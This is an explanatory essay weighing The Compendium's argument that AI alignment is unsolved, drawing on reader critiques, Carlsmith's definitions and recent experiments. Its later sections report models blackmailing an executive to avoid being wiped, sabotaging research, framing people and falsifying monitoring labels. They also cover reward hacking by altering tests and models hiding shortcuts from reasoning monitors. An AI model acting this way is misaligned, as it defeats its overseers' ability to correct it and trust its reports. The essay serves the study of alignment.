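# What The Compendium says solving AI alignment would actually require

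## What The Compendium is and how alignment fits into its case

The Compendium is a long online document about the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction. Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi published its first version in late 2024, for readers with no technical background. On its front page, The Compendium argues that companies are racing to build AI smarter than people, with backing from large technology firms and now governments, and that "no one knows how to keep control of these AIs".

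A chapter on AI safety takes up that last point by discussing alignment, which The Compendium defines as being able to make AI systems act on the goals, preferences and ethical principles that a person or group wants them to follow. The Compendium argues that aligning AI far more capable than people is among the hardest problems anyone has faced, and that current research is not on course to solve it.

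### The authors and the versions of the text

Leahy and Alfour wrote the document while at Conjecture, an AI safety company that Leahy co-founded in March 2022. Conjecture had its own technical proposal, called cognitive emulation. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* describes a approach in which engineers would build an AI system out of components, use language models sparingly and train them for specific, predictable tasks. The company contrasted this with a default path it considered risky, in which developers train one superintelligent model to be as general as possible and then give it tools and open access to the world. Clearer Thinking (2023), a podcast that interviewed Leahy, described Conjecture's aim as "boundable and corrigible" AI, which roughly means AI that has known limits on its abilities and that people can correct or switch off. In a March 2025 podcast episode, also titled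 *The Compendium*, Leahy and Alfour discussed alignment, corrigibility and boundedness as three levels of safety.

Miotti works with ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk. Leahy announced in March 2026 that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligent AI. In August 2026, in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, Bilge and Miotti pointed to a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judges whether its models are too dangerous.

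When Leahy, Alfour and colleagues announced The Compendium, they called it a "living document" and promised to update it as they learned more and changed their minds, so passages quoted in late 2024 may since have been reworded. Readers questioned some of its early numbers. One noticed that The Compendium compared the estimated $43,000 cost of training OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 with a recent $20 run of a much smaller version, and the authors agreed that they had mixed the sizes. The reader put the newer cost for the same size at $250, which is still a more than hundredfold drop. Another reader objected to a comparison between the electricity that AI data centres use and the yearly consumption of 1,000 American households, calculating that a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 150 megawatts, enough for some 121,000 households. The authors said they would check. They also said that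 shortly before publication they had cut a section on how their recommendations add up to preventing extinction, because they could not get the point across in time.

### The case in six steps

The summary that Leahy and colleagues published with the announcement gives the whole chain of argument. In order, it runs as follows.

1. Resources limit AI progress more than insight does. Companies with enough money, chips and electricity can keep making AI more capable without a theory of intelligence.
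2. AI will at some point do every task that a human can do on a computer. The authors call this artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI research is itself work on a computer, so AGI could do that too.
3. AI that conducts AI research would quickly lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human across nearly all intellectual work. After that would come what the authors call god-like AI, so far beyond humans that people would be powerless to control it. In the 2024 text they thought the move from "about as smart as humanity" to beyond every human scientific frontier could take weeks or months.
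4. Unless people have solved alignment by then, such AI would reshape the world with no regard for them. The authors compare this with the many species that humans have driven to extinction without bearing them any malice.
5. Solving alignment is beyond present efforts, and there is probably too little time left to change that.
6. People therefore have to stop the race through governance, by building global institutions mature enough to develop the technology responsibly.

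The thesis about alignment is the fifth step in The Compendium's case. According to the summary, living alongside such powerful AI would take Nobel-worthy discoveries, billions or even trillions of dollars, and advances in "fields that resist scientific understanding". The last requirement matters most to the argument because money alone cannot meet it. The unsolved problems in the safety chapter include finding out what people value and reconciling the values of different cultures, and no laboratory has a method for either.

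The summary implies, but does not state, that more investment would widen the gap between how capable AI is and how well people can align it. If resources limit capability while missing ideas limit alignment, then each extra billion dollars brings AGI closer and does much less for alignment. The Compendium is more guarded about timing than about difficulty, using the word "suspect" when it says there is not enough time.

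### What would follow if alignment were easy

If alignment turned out to be easy, AI might still improve as fast as The Compendium expects, and might still become god-like, but it would do what its developers intended. Extinction through indifference would no longer follow, so the case for stopping the race would need other grounds. The Compendium provides some when it describes companies and states that expect extreme power to go to whoever builds AGI first, since an AI aligned with "a person or group" could serve a very small group. But that argument is about who should hold the power, and it supports strict public control of AI companies much better than it supports the outright prohibition that ControlAI now wants.

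However, the conclusion does not require alignment to be extraordinarily hard, only to take longer than the time available. *How hard a problem is alignment* takes roughly this position: language models have properties that make the problem look easier than it did five years ago, but at the current rate of progress the field still does not look on track to solve it before superintelligence arrives. In the podcast episode *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviewed Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI. Christiano puts the chance at one in three that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control it. He describes a hope that AI systems will find the solution themselves while they speed up research. The Compendium rejects this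 hope on the ground that people would still have to check the results.

The Compendium's case for halting AGI development now depends on AGI arriving soon as well as on alignment being hard. If AGI were a century away, alignment could be as hard as The Compendium says and nobody would need to stop anything this decade.

Readers who objected to the fourth step, about losing control, mostly came back to alignment. The Compendium argues from the general principle that powerful entities control weaker ones. One reader answered that armies could overthrow most governments but seldom try, and that a small man can drive an enormous truck because it has a cab. He asked why a powerful AI should lack a similar means of control. Another reader doubted that AI would take over in a sudden coup, because a billion copies of a model would have as much trouble coordinating as human plotters do. This reader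 thought AI systems might instead gain influence gradually and legally.

One reply was that copies of one model can share the same training and nearly the same values, so they could act together far more easily than people can. The other was that if an AI obeys the law even when breaking it would serve its goals better, somebody has already largely aligned it. The second reply seems right, and it applies to the truck too. Alignment researchers are trying to build the equivalent of a driver's cab, so an argument that the problem is small cannot assume the cab already exists.

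### How developers train and adjust a language model

How developers make language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, helps explain why anyone doubts that they can build such a thing. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion of these numbers. Developers have the network predict each next word or word fragment in passages from an enormous collection of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers to raise the probability the network gives to the text that actually came next. Over trillions of fragments, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning.

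Programmers never write down what goals the model should have. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* contrasts this with the early decades of AI, when researchers tried to develop a working theory of cognition. They failed, and most engineers today train huge networks on huge amounts of data without trying to understand minds.

The model produced by this first stage only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add three more questions, since both happen in real documents. Developers change this behavior with fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's numbers in much the same way as the first stage but uses different data.

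Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes a step beyond imitation, and *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025) explains how it works. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer. Developers then train another network, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual version, if answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the score comes only at the end of an answer, the training has to favour early words that lead to a high-scoring answer.

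Developers use this procedure both to keep chatbots from giving harmful answers and to make them better at planning, summarising or research. *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* identifies this dual use as a source of tension.

RLHF also falls short of the definition of alignment. Alignment concerns what people intend, while the reward model learns which of the available answers people preferred. The difference is small when a rater can check an answer. When the rater cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing one, training rewards the convincing one, and this would usually be the case with AI far beyond human ability. The Compendium goes further and calls fine-tuning and RLHF "Whack-A-Mole fixes", arguing that they teach a system not to show bad behaviour but leave the underlying problem in place.

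Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. They might look for a pattern of activity that appears whenever a text involves deception, then strengthen or suppress the pattern and see whether the model's answers change. With good enough methods, developers could check what a model is aiming at without having to trust what it writes. That is still some way off, and *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* treats interpretability as a foundation for a possible future science of artificial minds.

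### The missing step from misaligned to indifferent

Several early readers complained that The Compendium argues that nobody knows how to give an AI the right goals, but mostly assumes that the AI will end up with goals indifferent to human survival. One reader noted that the chapter on catastrophe ends by asking why god-like AI would not care about humanity. The safety chapter, which should answer that question, defines alignment and explains why it is hard, but never quite says why failure would mean indifference. This reader also pointed out that today's chatbots know a lot about human values and usually act as if they were at least partly aligned. Why should a modest difference in values do so much more harm as AI grows more powerful?

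In the passages that readers quoted, The Compendium comes closest to an answer with the assertion that as AI systems become more powerful, "they will pursue goals that will diverge from our own". The comparison with species that humans have wiped out doesn't answer the question either. Another reader countered that as people grew more capable, they also set up nature reserves, and some now work on bringing back the mammoth.

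A closely related complaint was that the document had no detailed argument for why god-like AI would lead to extinction. The authors replied that several people had told them the same. They said the criticism came much more from technical readers than from the non-technical readers they were writing for, and that they were working on improving the arguments.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) makes the step explicit in a parallel case written on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. It lists as separate claims that superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that the goals are very likely to be wrong, and that building a superintelligence with wrong goals would be lethal. Readers can dispute any one of these claims alone. The Compendium's summary uses the single word "indifferent" to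 cover all three.

The gap affects the two parts of The Compendium's warning, loss of control and extinction, differently. If nobody can reliably set an AI's goals, people would be gambling on how a god-like AI treats them, which is already a loss of control. The warning about extinction also depends on the claim that this gamble would almost certainly go badly, and the quality of present models does not settle that claim either way. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for staff at the AI company Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

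## The problems The Compendium says alignment includes

The Compendium uses "alignment" to cover far more than getting a chatbot to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which is what developers usually mean by aligning one. Its safety chapter includes finding out what people want and reconciling it across cultures, predicting the consequences of actions, building procedures and institutions that keep outcomes in line with what people want (called "process design"), and understanding cognition. The arguments that these problems are hard are much stronger for some than for others.

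### Finding out what people want

The Compendium argues that the difficulty "explodes" as we move from one individual to groups and then to humanity. Cultures, religions and countries disagree about immigration, how far the state should intervene, and what is moral. Leahy and colleagues ask how anyone could resolve such disagreements into "a fixed set of values", and they see little scientific progress on the question. They expect that if people fail to resolve them, AI systems will end up defending "a shadow of what we actually care about".

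Part of this worry is out of date. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes a 2019 debate between Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, three leading AI researchers, about whether AI would ever understand human values. At the time, leading systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, which taught it nothing about what people care about. Language models learn from text full of people's hopes, complaints and moral arguments. The blogger Dynomight thinks it would be hard to stop a capable AI from learning human values, because they are an important and not very complicated part of the world it has to model. But Dynomight also warns that superintelligent AI may change the world so much that its training no longer covers the situations it faces. An AI could also know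 what people value without caring about it.

Knowing better what each person wants would not settle their disagreements. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo must choose one of three policies, A, B and C. From best to worst, Ann ranks them A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cleo ranks them C, A, B. Ann and Cleo prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. Whichever policy the group adopts, two of its three members would vote to replace it.

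Each person's ranking is consistent, yet majority voting gives the group no stable ranking, so the order of the votes decides the result. If the group votes on A against B and puts the winner up against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can always give a consistent group ranking and also meet three modest conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, it ranks each pair of options based only on how people rank that pair, and no single person dictates the outcome.

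So a developer who hopes to find humanity's one ranking of possible futures and build it into a machine may be looking for something that doesn't exist. This is a serious objection to giving AI a fixed set of values, but a much weaker objection to the idea that people can live with AI. Parliaments pass budgets, and people with incompatible religions share cities, without a complete ranking of possible societies. The cycle also arises only with certain patterns of disagreement. It could not arise if A, B and C were low, medium and high spending, and everyone liked an option less the further it was from their favourite.

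People also agree about many things. One reply in the discussion under *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* was that AI could improve the world in ways that please almost everyone, for instance by saving someone who is dying of cancer. That reply doesn't address questions that divide people, such as immigration, and it isn't always easy to tell which kind of question one is facing. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* argues that people absorb both principles that all cultures share and principles peculiar to their own, and can't tell by introspection which ones a given answer relies on. It proposes an approach to AI safety that treats disagreement as permanent.

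One early reader of The Compendium suggested that developers could do that in practice by aligning AI to a constitution, a written statement of how it should act. The constitution would include rules for settling conflicts of values and for making amendments. Ann, Ben and Cleo might adopt a rule that the existing policy stays until all three agree to change it. Two of them would still be unhappy, but an AI working for them would have clear instructions. This is the best reply to the first problem, since people who can't agree on outcomes can often agree on a procedure.

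Someone still has to write the constitution, and written rules can't anticipate every case. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a constitution whose wording implies that an AI should lie about its own safety when it thinks a terrorist is questioning it. If the writers never considered that case, it may be hard to say what they intended. Carlsmith thinks the worst cases are much clearer, because the writers would immediately reject wording that implied the AI should try to kill everyone. An amendment rule also creates a risk, because an AI that advises people on amendments can influence what they choose. And a constitution helps only if training makes the model follow it, which experiments would have to test.

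### Predicting consequences

An AI with settled instructions can still do damage if nobody can predict the consequences of its actions. According to The Compendium, better prediction "requires better science in every technical field". In *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the document, Leahy described aligning a superintelligence as solving "all of moral philosophy, all of economics, all of science" with software full of bugs.

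Taken literally, this requirement is too strong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and supervising an AI that files tax returns doesn't require better geology. The requirement makes sense only for an AI that acts in every field at once and faster than people can run trials, which is roughly what The Compendium expects of superintelligence.

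The reader who proposed a constitution also suggested asking the AI what an action will do before letting it act. If the model can predict the effects, people wouldn't have to master the science themselves. Researchers call the problem of getting truthful answers in this situation eliciting latent knowledge. The knowledge is latent because the model uses it internally but may not report it.

To see why this is hard, suppose an AI designs a drug and internally predicts that the drug will cause liver damage after ten years, too late for any trial to catch. Developers have trained the AI to answer questions about drugs by rewarding answers that match what experts find. A model that reports its own predictions would score well in this training if those predictions are good, but a model that reports whatever the experts will conclude would score just as well. Their answers match on every question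 the experts can check, so the rewards can't favour the honest model, even though only that model would report the liver damage.

The reply therefore narrows the problem from all of science to honesty. This helps, but researchers still have no general method that guarantees an AI will answer truthfully when people can't check. Some consequences may also be impossible to predict. Another reader pointed out that in a chaotic system a tiny measurement error can completely change the result, which limits even a very powerful AI. The honest answer would then be "I don't know", and people would again have to rely on careful trials.

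### Process design

The argument about process design relies mostly on comparisons with politics, economics and history. The Compendium also points out that a complete neuroscience would not explain how a company works, and argues that fully understanding a language model's insides would likewise not explain most research efforts at the frontier of AI. In the podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, Leahy used the US government as his example, citing a recent news story about the killing of a squirrel. He doubted that any individual had wanted the squirrel killed and attributed its death to bugs in the system.

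These comparisons do show that parts can each work as intended and still produce a result that nobody intended. For example, if ten fishing companies each had an AI that obeyed its owner perfectly and caught as many fish as was profitable, the fish stock could collapse without any AI disobeying. Researchers use the term "multipolar failure" for disasters caused by interactions among many AI systems or their owners, and one reader took process design to be partly an attempt to prevent them.

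One objection is that overfishing needs a quota, which governments know how to set without any progress in AI. Carlsmith makes this point more generally. He thinks discussions of alignment too often conflate how to stop AI systems from seeking power in unintended ways with how to make sure things go well when AI systems hold power that people gave them. It makes sense to separate these questions because different people have the skills to answer them. The second still isn't easy. Officials regulating AI systems that work much faster than they do would have a harder job than a fisheries ministry, though we can't tell how much harder from the comparisons alone. The reader who raised multipolar failure asked for stronger connections to AI, and without them this is the weakest of the four arguments.

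### Understanding cognition

The Compendium says humanity "lacks a formal theory of intelligence". In the podcast, Leahy used a result about sorting to illustrate what such a theory might provide. Sorting a list by comparing two items at a time takes a minimum number of comparisons, however clever the method. Ten items can come in 3,628,800 orders, and a comparison can't be relied on to rule out more than half of those still possible, so every method needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case. For n items, the minimum grows roughly as n log n. Leahy wants similar results about intelligence, such as a proof that any system able to drive a car must have at least a certain amount of it. Nobody can yet state such a claim precisely, and he expects the work to take generations.

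AI companies instead have scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's average error in guessing text will fall as developers add chips and data. They don't predict which abilities a model will have at a given level of error. Leahy compares them to the work of Victorian naturalists, who correctly grouped lions with tigers but lacked the deeper pattern that genetics later supplied.

Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* also argues that getting machines to grasp what people mean by their instructions requires understanding intelligence itself. Its example is a command on an old computer, short for "Do What I Mean", that reinterpreted faulty instructions and surprisingly often matched what the user had meant. Since the article appeared, language models have become very good at working out what vague requests mean, and developing that ability did not require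 a theory of intelligence.

This is a problem for The Compendium's argument, which starts from the claim that companies make AI more capable by adding resources, without insight. If capability doesn't need a theory, it is unclear why alignment should. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) goes further, arguing that interpretability is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment and that detecting bad behaviour matters more than preventing it.

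Leahy's best answer is that trial and error improves capability much more dependably than trustworthiness, because broken code fails at once while bad behaviour that nobody can check goes uncorrected. For example, a dog that has already had breakfast may beg for another from someone who doesn't know about the first, and feeding it teaches it that begging works. This argument seems right, and it is a good reason to want some understanding of what happens inside a model. But the problem calls for a reliable way to tell what a particular model is aiming at, which might be far easier to get than a formal theory of intelligence.

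Leahy accepts that people could solve alignment in small steps. Companies would stop after each new model until researchers understood every part of it, and only then build the next. He doesn't claim this is realistic. He complains that companies that describe their approach as iterative take the largest step they think they can get away with, which he compares to making explosives by mixing chemicals as fast as possible.

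### Why the definition and the problems don't match

The Compendium's definition of alignment mentions only "a person or group", so a company could meet it without reconciling any two cultures. One reader objected that the definition didn't match the discussion that followed, and that the concept was too vague, broad and unverifiable to be useful. He suggested Richard Ngo's essay *Defining alignment research* as a guide to adapting it.

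The objection about the mismatch is correct, and Leahy's interview with the Future of Life Institute helps explain the mismatch. He describes alignment as a causal link that runs from human values, through a superintelligence, to what happens in the world. He assumes that a superintelligence, once it exists, controls the future, so any values people fail to pass through it are lost. If so, aligning the AI is the same task as arranging a good future, which includes dealing with moral disagreement, economics and institutions. Without that assumption, AI is still very powerful, but the world keeps its courts, elections and off switches, and people can continue to argue about their values after they build it.

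The two meanings can conflict. An AI that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned under the written definition but disastrously misaligned under the broader one.

### A less demanding standard

Carlsmith defines success by two goals. The first is to avoid a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended and become the dominant actors on the planet. The second is to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases. People have solved the alignment problem, in his sense, if they achieve both goals, have built superintelligent agents, and can safely use those agents' main abilities.

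He also allows for less than a full solution. People can avoid the problem by not building superintelligent agents, perhaps getting many of the benefits from narrower AI. Or they can handle it by building such agents and using them only where that is safe, for instance on mathematics. Several standards that others have in mind are much stricter than his.

| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
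| Complete alignment | AI fully shares the values people would endorse after ideal reflection |
| Safety at all scales | People can safely build the most powerful AI agents that are possible |
| Fully competitive safety | People can do so while keeping pace with extremely incautious developers |
| Permanent safety | People never lose control to AI at any later time |
| Carlsmith's standard | People avoid losing control and can safely use the main abilities of a superintelligence, including one only just powerful enough to qualify |

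The choice of standard matters most for the problem of values. The argument for complete alignment concerns an AI that nobody can stop or correct and that pursues its long-term goals without limit, so that a small error in those goals eventually ruins everything. Developers would then need a complete account of what people want, or at least a reliable way for the AI to work it out. If people can correct the AI and it follows ordinary rules such as not lying, developers don't need a complete theory of ethics first. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* likewise calls for "robust reasonable compliance", while others want an AI that loves humanity.

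Predicting consequences becomes easier too, because a trustworthy superintelligence could help with the science. It could also help design the next generation of AI, or report that it can't find a safe way to build one. Honesty remains almost as hard a problem. People would still need to know that the AI wasn't hiding a bid for power or giving them bad advice about its successors, and Carlsmith explicitly requires AI to be motivated to help keep later systems safe. His standard removes most of the moral philosophy from the task but leaves much of the work on cognition.

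Carlsmith's definition also leaves out some of the difficulty. It requires only access to the benefits, so a totalitarian regime that used superintelligence for terrible ends could still have solved the problem in his sense. So could a careful developer who succeeded when a rogue AI was already loose. He acknowledges that solving his version is far from enough on its own.

A more basic objection is that a superintelligence that only gives advice would still be in charge, since it could steer people through that advice. Carlsmith does not assume that a superintelligence would escape all outside limits and correction, but that does not show that people could keep one in check. The size of the alignment problem depends more on whether they could than on anything in moral philosophy.

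### Leahy's reply to proposals for safe superintelligence

In a later post, *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Leahy supposes for the sake of argument that somebody has a research plan that would produce a superintelligence people can control. He argues that the researchers would learn how to build an uncontrolled one before they finished, because that is vastly easier and lies on the same technical path. They might then build it by accident, someone might leave the project with the knowledge, or an outsider might learn it from a published paper.

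One commenter restated the post's possible ways out as absolute secrecy and control, a safe technology that has nothing in common with the unsafe kind, or a global ban. Leahy thinks an enforced ban has to come before anyone starts on a plan for safe superintelligence. The argument works against both Carlsmith's standard and complete alignment, because it requires only that control be somewhat harder than doing without it.

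Another commenter denied even that. He argued that developers have to control a model to make it useful, and that GPT-3.5 was much more useful than GPT-3 mainly because OpenAI had used RLHF to aim it at goals, not because it was much more intelligent. His argument holds for the control that customers notice, but commercial pressure does little about misbehaviour they can't detect, which is what worries Leahy.

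*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* offers a different defence, that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. Its author added a condition in the discussion of Leahy's post, that safe systems hold the vast majority of computing power. Others replied that an attacker may need very little computing power, for example to help somebody release smallpox, and that the first unsafe superintelligence might be running on a laboratory's own servers with plenty of chips. A safe system that arrives later could still win, but a lot would have to go right. The unsafe system would have to take a while to establish itself and fail to sabotage its rivals in the meantime. Developers would also have to get the safe system right under pressure, and it would probably have to end up stronger than the unsafe one.

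The weak point in Leahy's argument is the claim that unsafe superintelligence is vastly easier to build than safe superintelligence, because the post gives no evidence for it. One commenter suggested that a ban could give researchers time to narrow the difference by writing the equivalent of a textbook on building safe superintelligence, which people would tend to follow if the instructions were simple enough. Another replied that nobody can know how large the difference is, so any developer free to try will be tempted to deploy too early.

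## What experiments show about current alignment techniques

The Compendium criticizes the methods AI companies rely on today. It calls RLHF and fine-tuning "Whack-A-Mole fixes" that treat only symptoms, and it applies the same label to scalable oversight, a family of methods meant to let people judge AI work that is too hard for them to check unaided. It adds that training problems away encourages hiding them. It also argues that interpretability would fall short even if it succeeded completely, and illustrates this with an analogy between neuroscience and a company.

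Experiments could contradict at least part of The Compendium's account. If training only suppresses symptoms, training against a failure should make it rarer in situations that resemble the training examples and leave it about as common as before elsewhere. If developers punish a visible sign of bad behaviour, the sign should fade faster than the behaviour. The company analogy is harder to test because it depends on a complete understanding that nobody has. Researchers can at least check whether their partial understanding helps them predict or correct behaviour that they would have missed by watching from outside.

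### Chatbots that became agents

When The Compendium appeared, a reader on the LessWrong forum asked what evidence supported the whack-a-mole charge, since models that learn to avoid bad behaviour in some cases seem to avoid it in others too. A researcher replied with three papers from October 2024, one of them his own. All three found that refusals carried over poorly from chatbots to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. A model that refused to explain how to do something harmful might still do it when given the tools.

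The response was that models differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-4o fitted the pattern, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused in 85% of cases. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, also did better in the browser, which suggested that the weaker models had failed to see the consequences of their actions. On this view, if a model could complete only 85% of the tasks it could correctly describe, nobody would conclude that it was merely imitating reasoning. The researcher accepted that some smarter models did better but still found the gap worrying.

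If the gap arose because the models lacked foresight, more capable models should close it without new safety work. If it arose because their safety training covered only conversation, it should last until developers train them on something else. Anthropic's Claude 4 models were more capable and still sometimes behaved badly as agents, and the company's researchers later attributed this mostly to their training.

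### Training on cases and training on reasons

In a 2025 study, Anthropic placed models from across the industry in invented dilemmas. In one, an AI agent reads in company emails that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Models sometimes tried to blackmail him over the affair.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible explanations for Claude 4's failures: the safety training accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills encouraged it, or the safety training left gaps. It attributes the failures mostly to gaps. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, so in an unfamiliar setting it seems to have fallen back on the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when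 the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this account. Further reinforcement learning also made models behave better, which would be unexpected if reinforcement learning had caused the failures.

The researchers first generated dilemmas much like those in the tests, kept about 10,000 examples in which the AI did not misbehave, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. Using the model that scores answers in Anthropic's RLHF to choose the examples worked even less well. The rate fell to about 3% when the researchers then used examples in which the AI also reasoned about the ethics of its actions.

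In the last set of examples, a person rather than the AI faces the dilemma, perhaps because breaking a rule would help them reach a reasonable goal. The person asks the AI, which has no tools, for advice.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text, in tokens (words or word fragments) | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI resists | About 30 million | 15% |
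| Similar dilemmas in which the AI resists and gives ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas | About 3 million | About 1% |

The advice result is the best evidence against the whack-a-mole charge. Training on advice conversations changed how the model acted as an agent in situations the training never described, and it took far less text than training on near-copies of the test. The advice-trained model also had the best overall misbehaviour score on a separate automated assessment. The quality of the reasoning mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution more closely, and when the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

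Training on the near-copies, on the other hand, improved scores on the tests they resembled but did not reduce misbehaviour in the separate audits, as The Compendium would predict. Anthropic had used such examples in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmails anyone in the test but misbehaves in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. This kind of fix can be worse than useless because it removes a warning sign without correcting the underlying problem.

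Both results came from fine-tuning, so The Compendium is wrong to call fine-tuning in general "whack-a-mole," though the label is fair for one way of choosing the examples.

Kutasov and colleagues got a further improvement from text that contained no demonstrations. Before a model's chat training, they trained it on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, which reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They did not write the stories to be about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. In another experiment, they added descriptions of tools to chat-based safety training. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the tests improved faster, which suggests that the chat-to-agent gap of 2024 had a fairly mundane cause.

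It is less clear how deep the change goes. After the constitution training, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the difference persists in Opus 4.5. This is roughly what one would expect if the model had partly learned to describe a character without fully adopting it. Researchers also keep finding new failures. In July 2026 Anthropic published four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels for AI monitoring and coached whistleblowers. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also works at Anthropic, so the company is reporting that its own training methods are unreliable even though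 it has good reason to advertise them.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might alter the test that its program has to pass. The rewards themselves cause this behavior, and good advice does not remove that cause while cheating still earns reward.

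Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch shortcuts. Developers might naturally penalise a model whenever this reasoning mentions one. Google did so by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes.

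During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty very probably caused the rise in unmentioned shortcuts.

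Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them, leaving 11 unmentioned. If shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them, it would take 126 by the end, with 80 mentioned and 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by about a tenth. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was more than half solved.

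This supports The Compendium's claim that training problems away encourages hiding them, but only for a specific mistake. The mistake was penalising what the model wrote in its reasoning, and Google cites the episode as a reason not to do so. Most alignment training doesn't target the reasoning, though RLHF has a milder version of the same weakness because raters can only reward what they see. It is also somewhat reassuring that the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts under direct pressure not to. A developer who read the reasoning would have discovered the habit, though not every instance of it.

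It is unclear whether that will last. Cheng pointed out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what appears in its written reasoning better than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not yet exist.

### Looking inside the model

If written reasoning becomes less informative, developers will need another way to find out what a model is doing, and interpretability is the main candidate. The ambitious version, mechanistic interpretability, is the attempt to reverse-engineer a model by identifying which parts perform each task and how they interact.

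Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues against mechanistic interpretability in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). One of his reasons is that a leading model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph. An explanation that short will leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. He thinks AI researchers should start from larger patterns, as meteorologists do when they forecast rain without tracking molecules.

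He also points to the field's record:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values.
- In 2021 researchers found sentences that strongly activated a single neuron in the language model BERT and seemed to share a theme. With a different dataset the theme disappeared.
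- In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that handled one task. A slight change in the task's format made their explanation noticeably worse.
- Sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's activity down into a small number of meaningful components, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Google DeepMind gave them lower priority in March 2025.

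Hendrycks wants researchers to keep looking inside models, but he disagrees with the mechanistic school about the level at which to look. He favours representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons, and says his group has used it to make models more honest and harder to attack.

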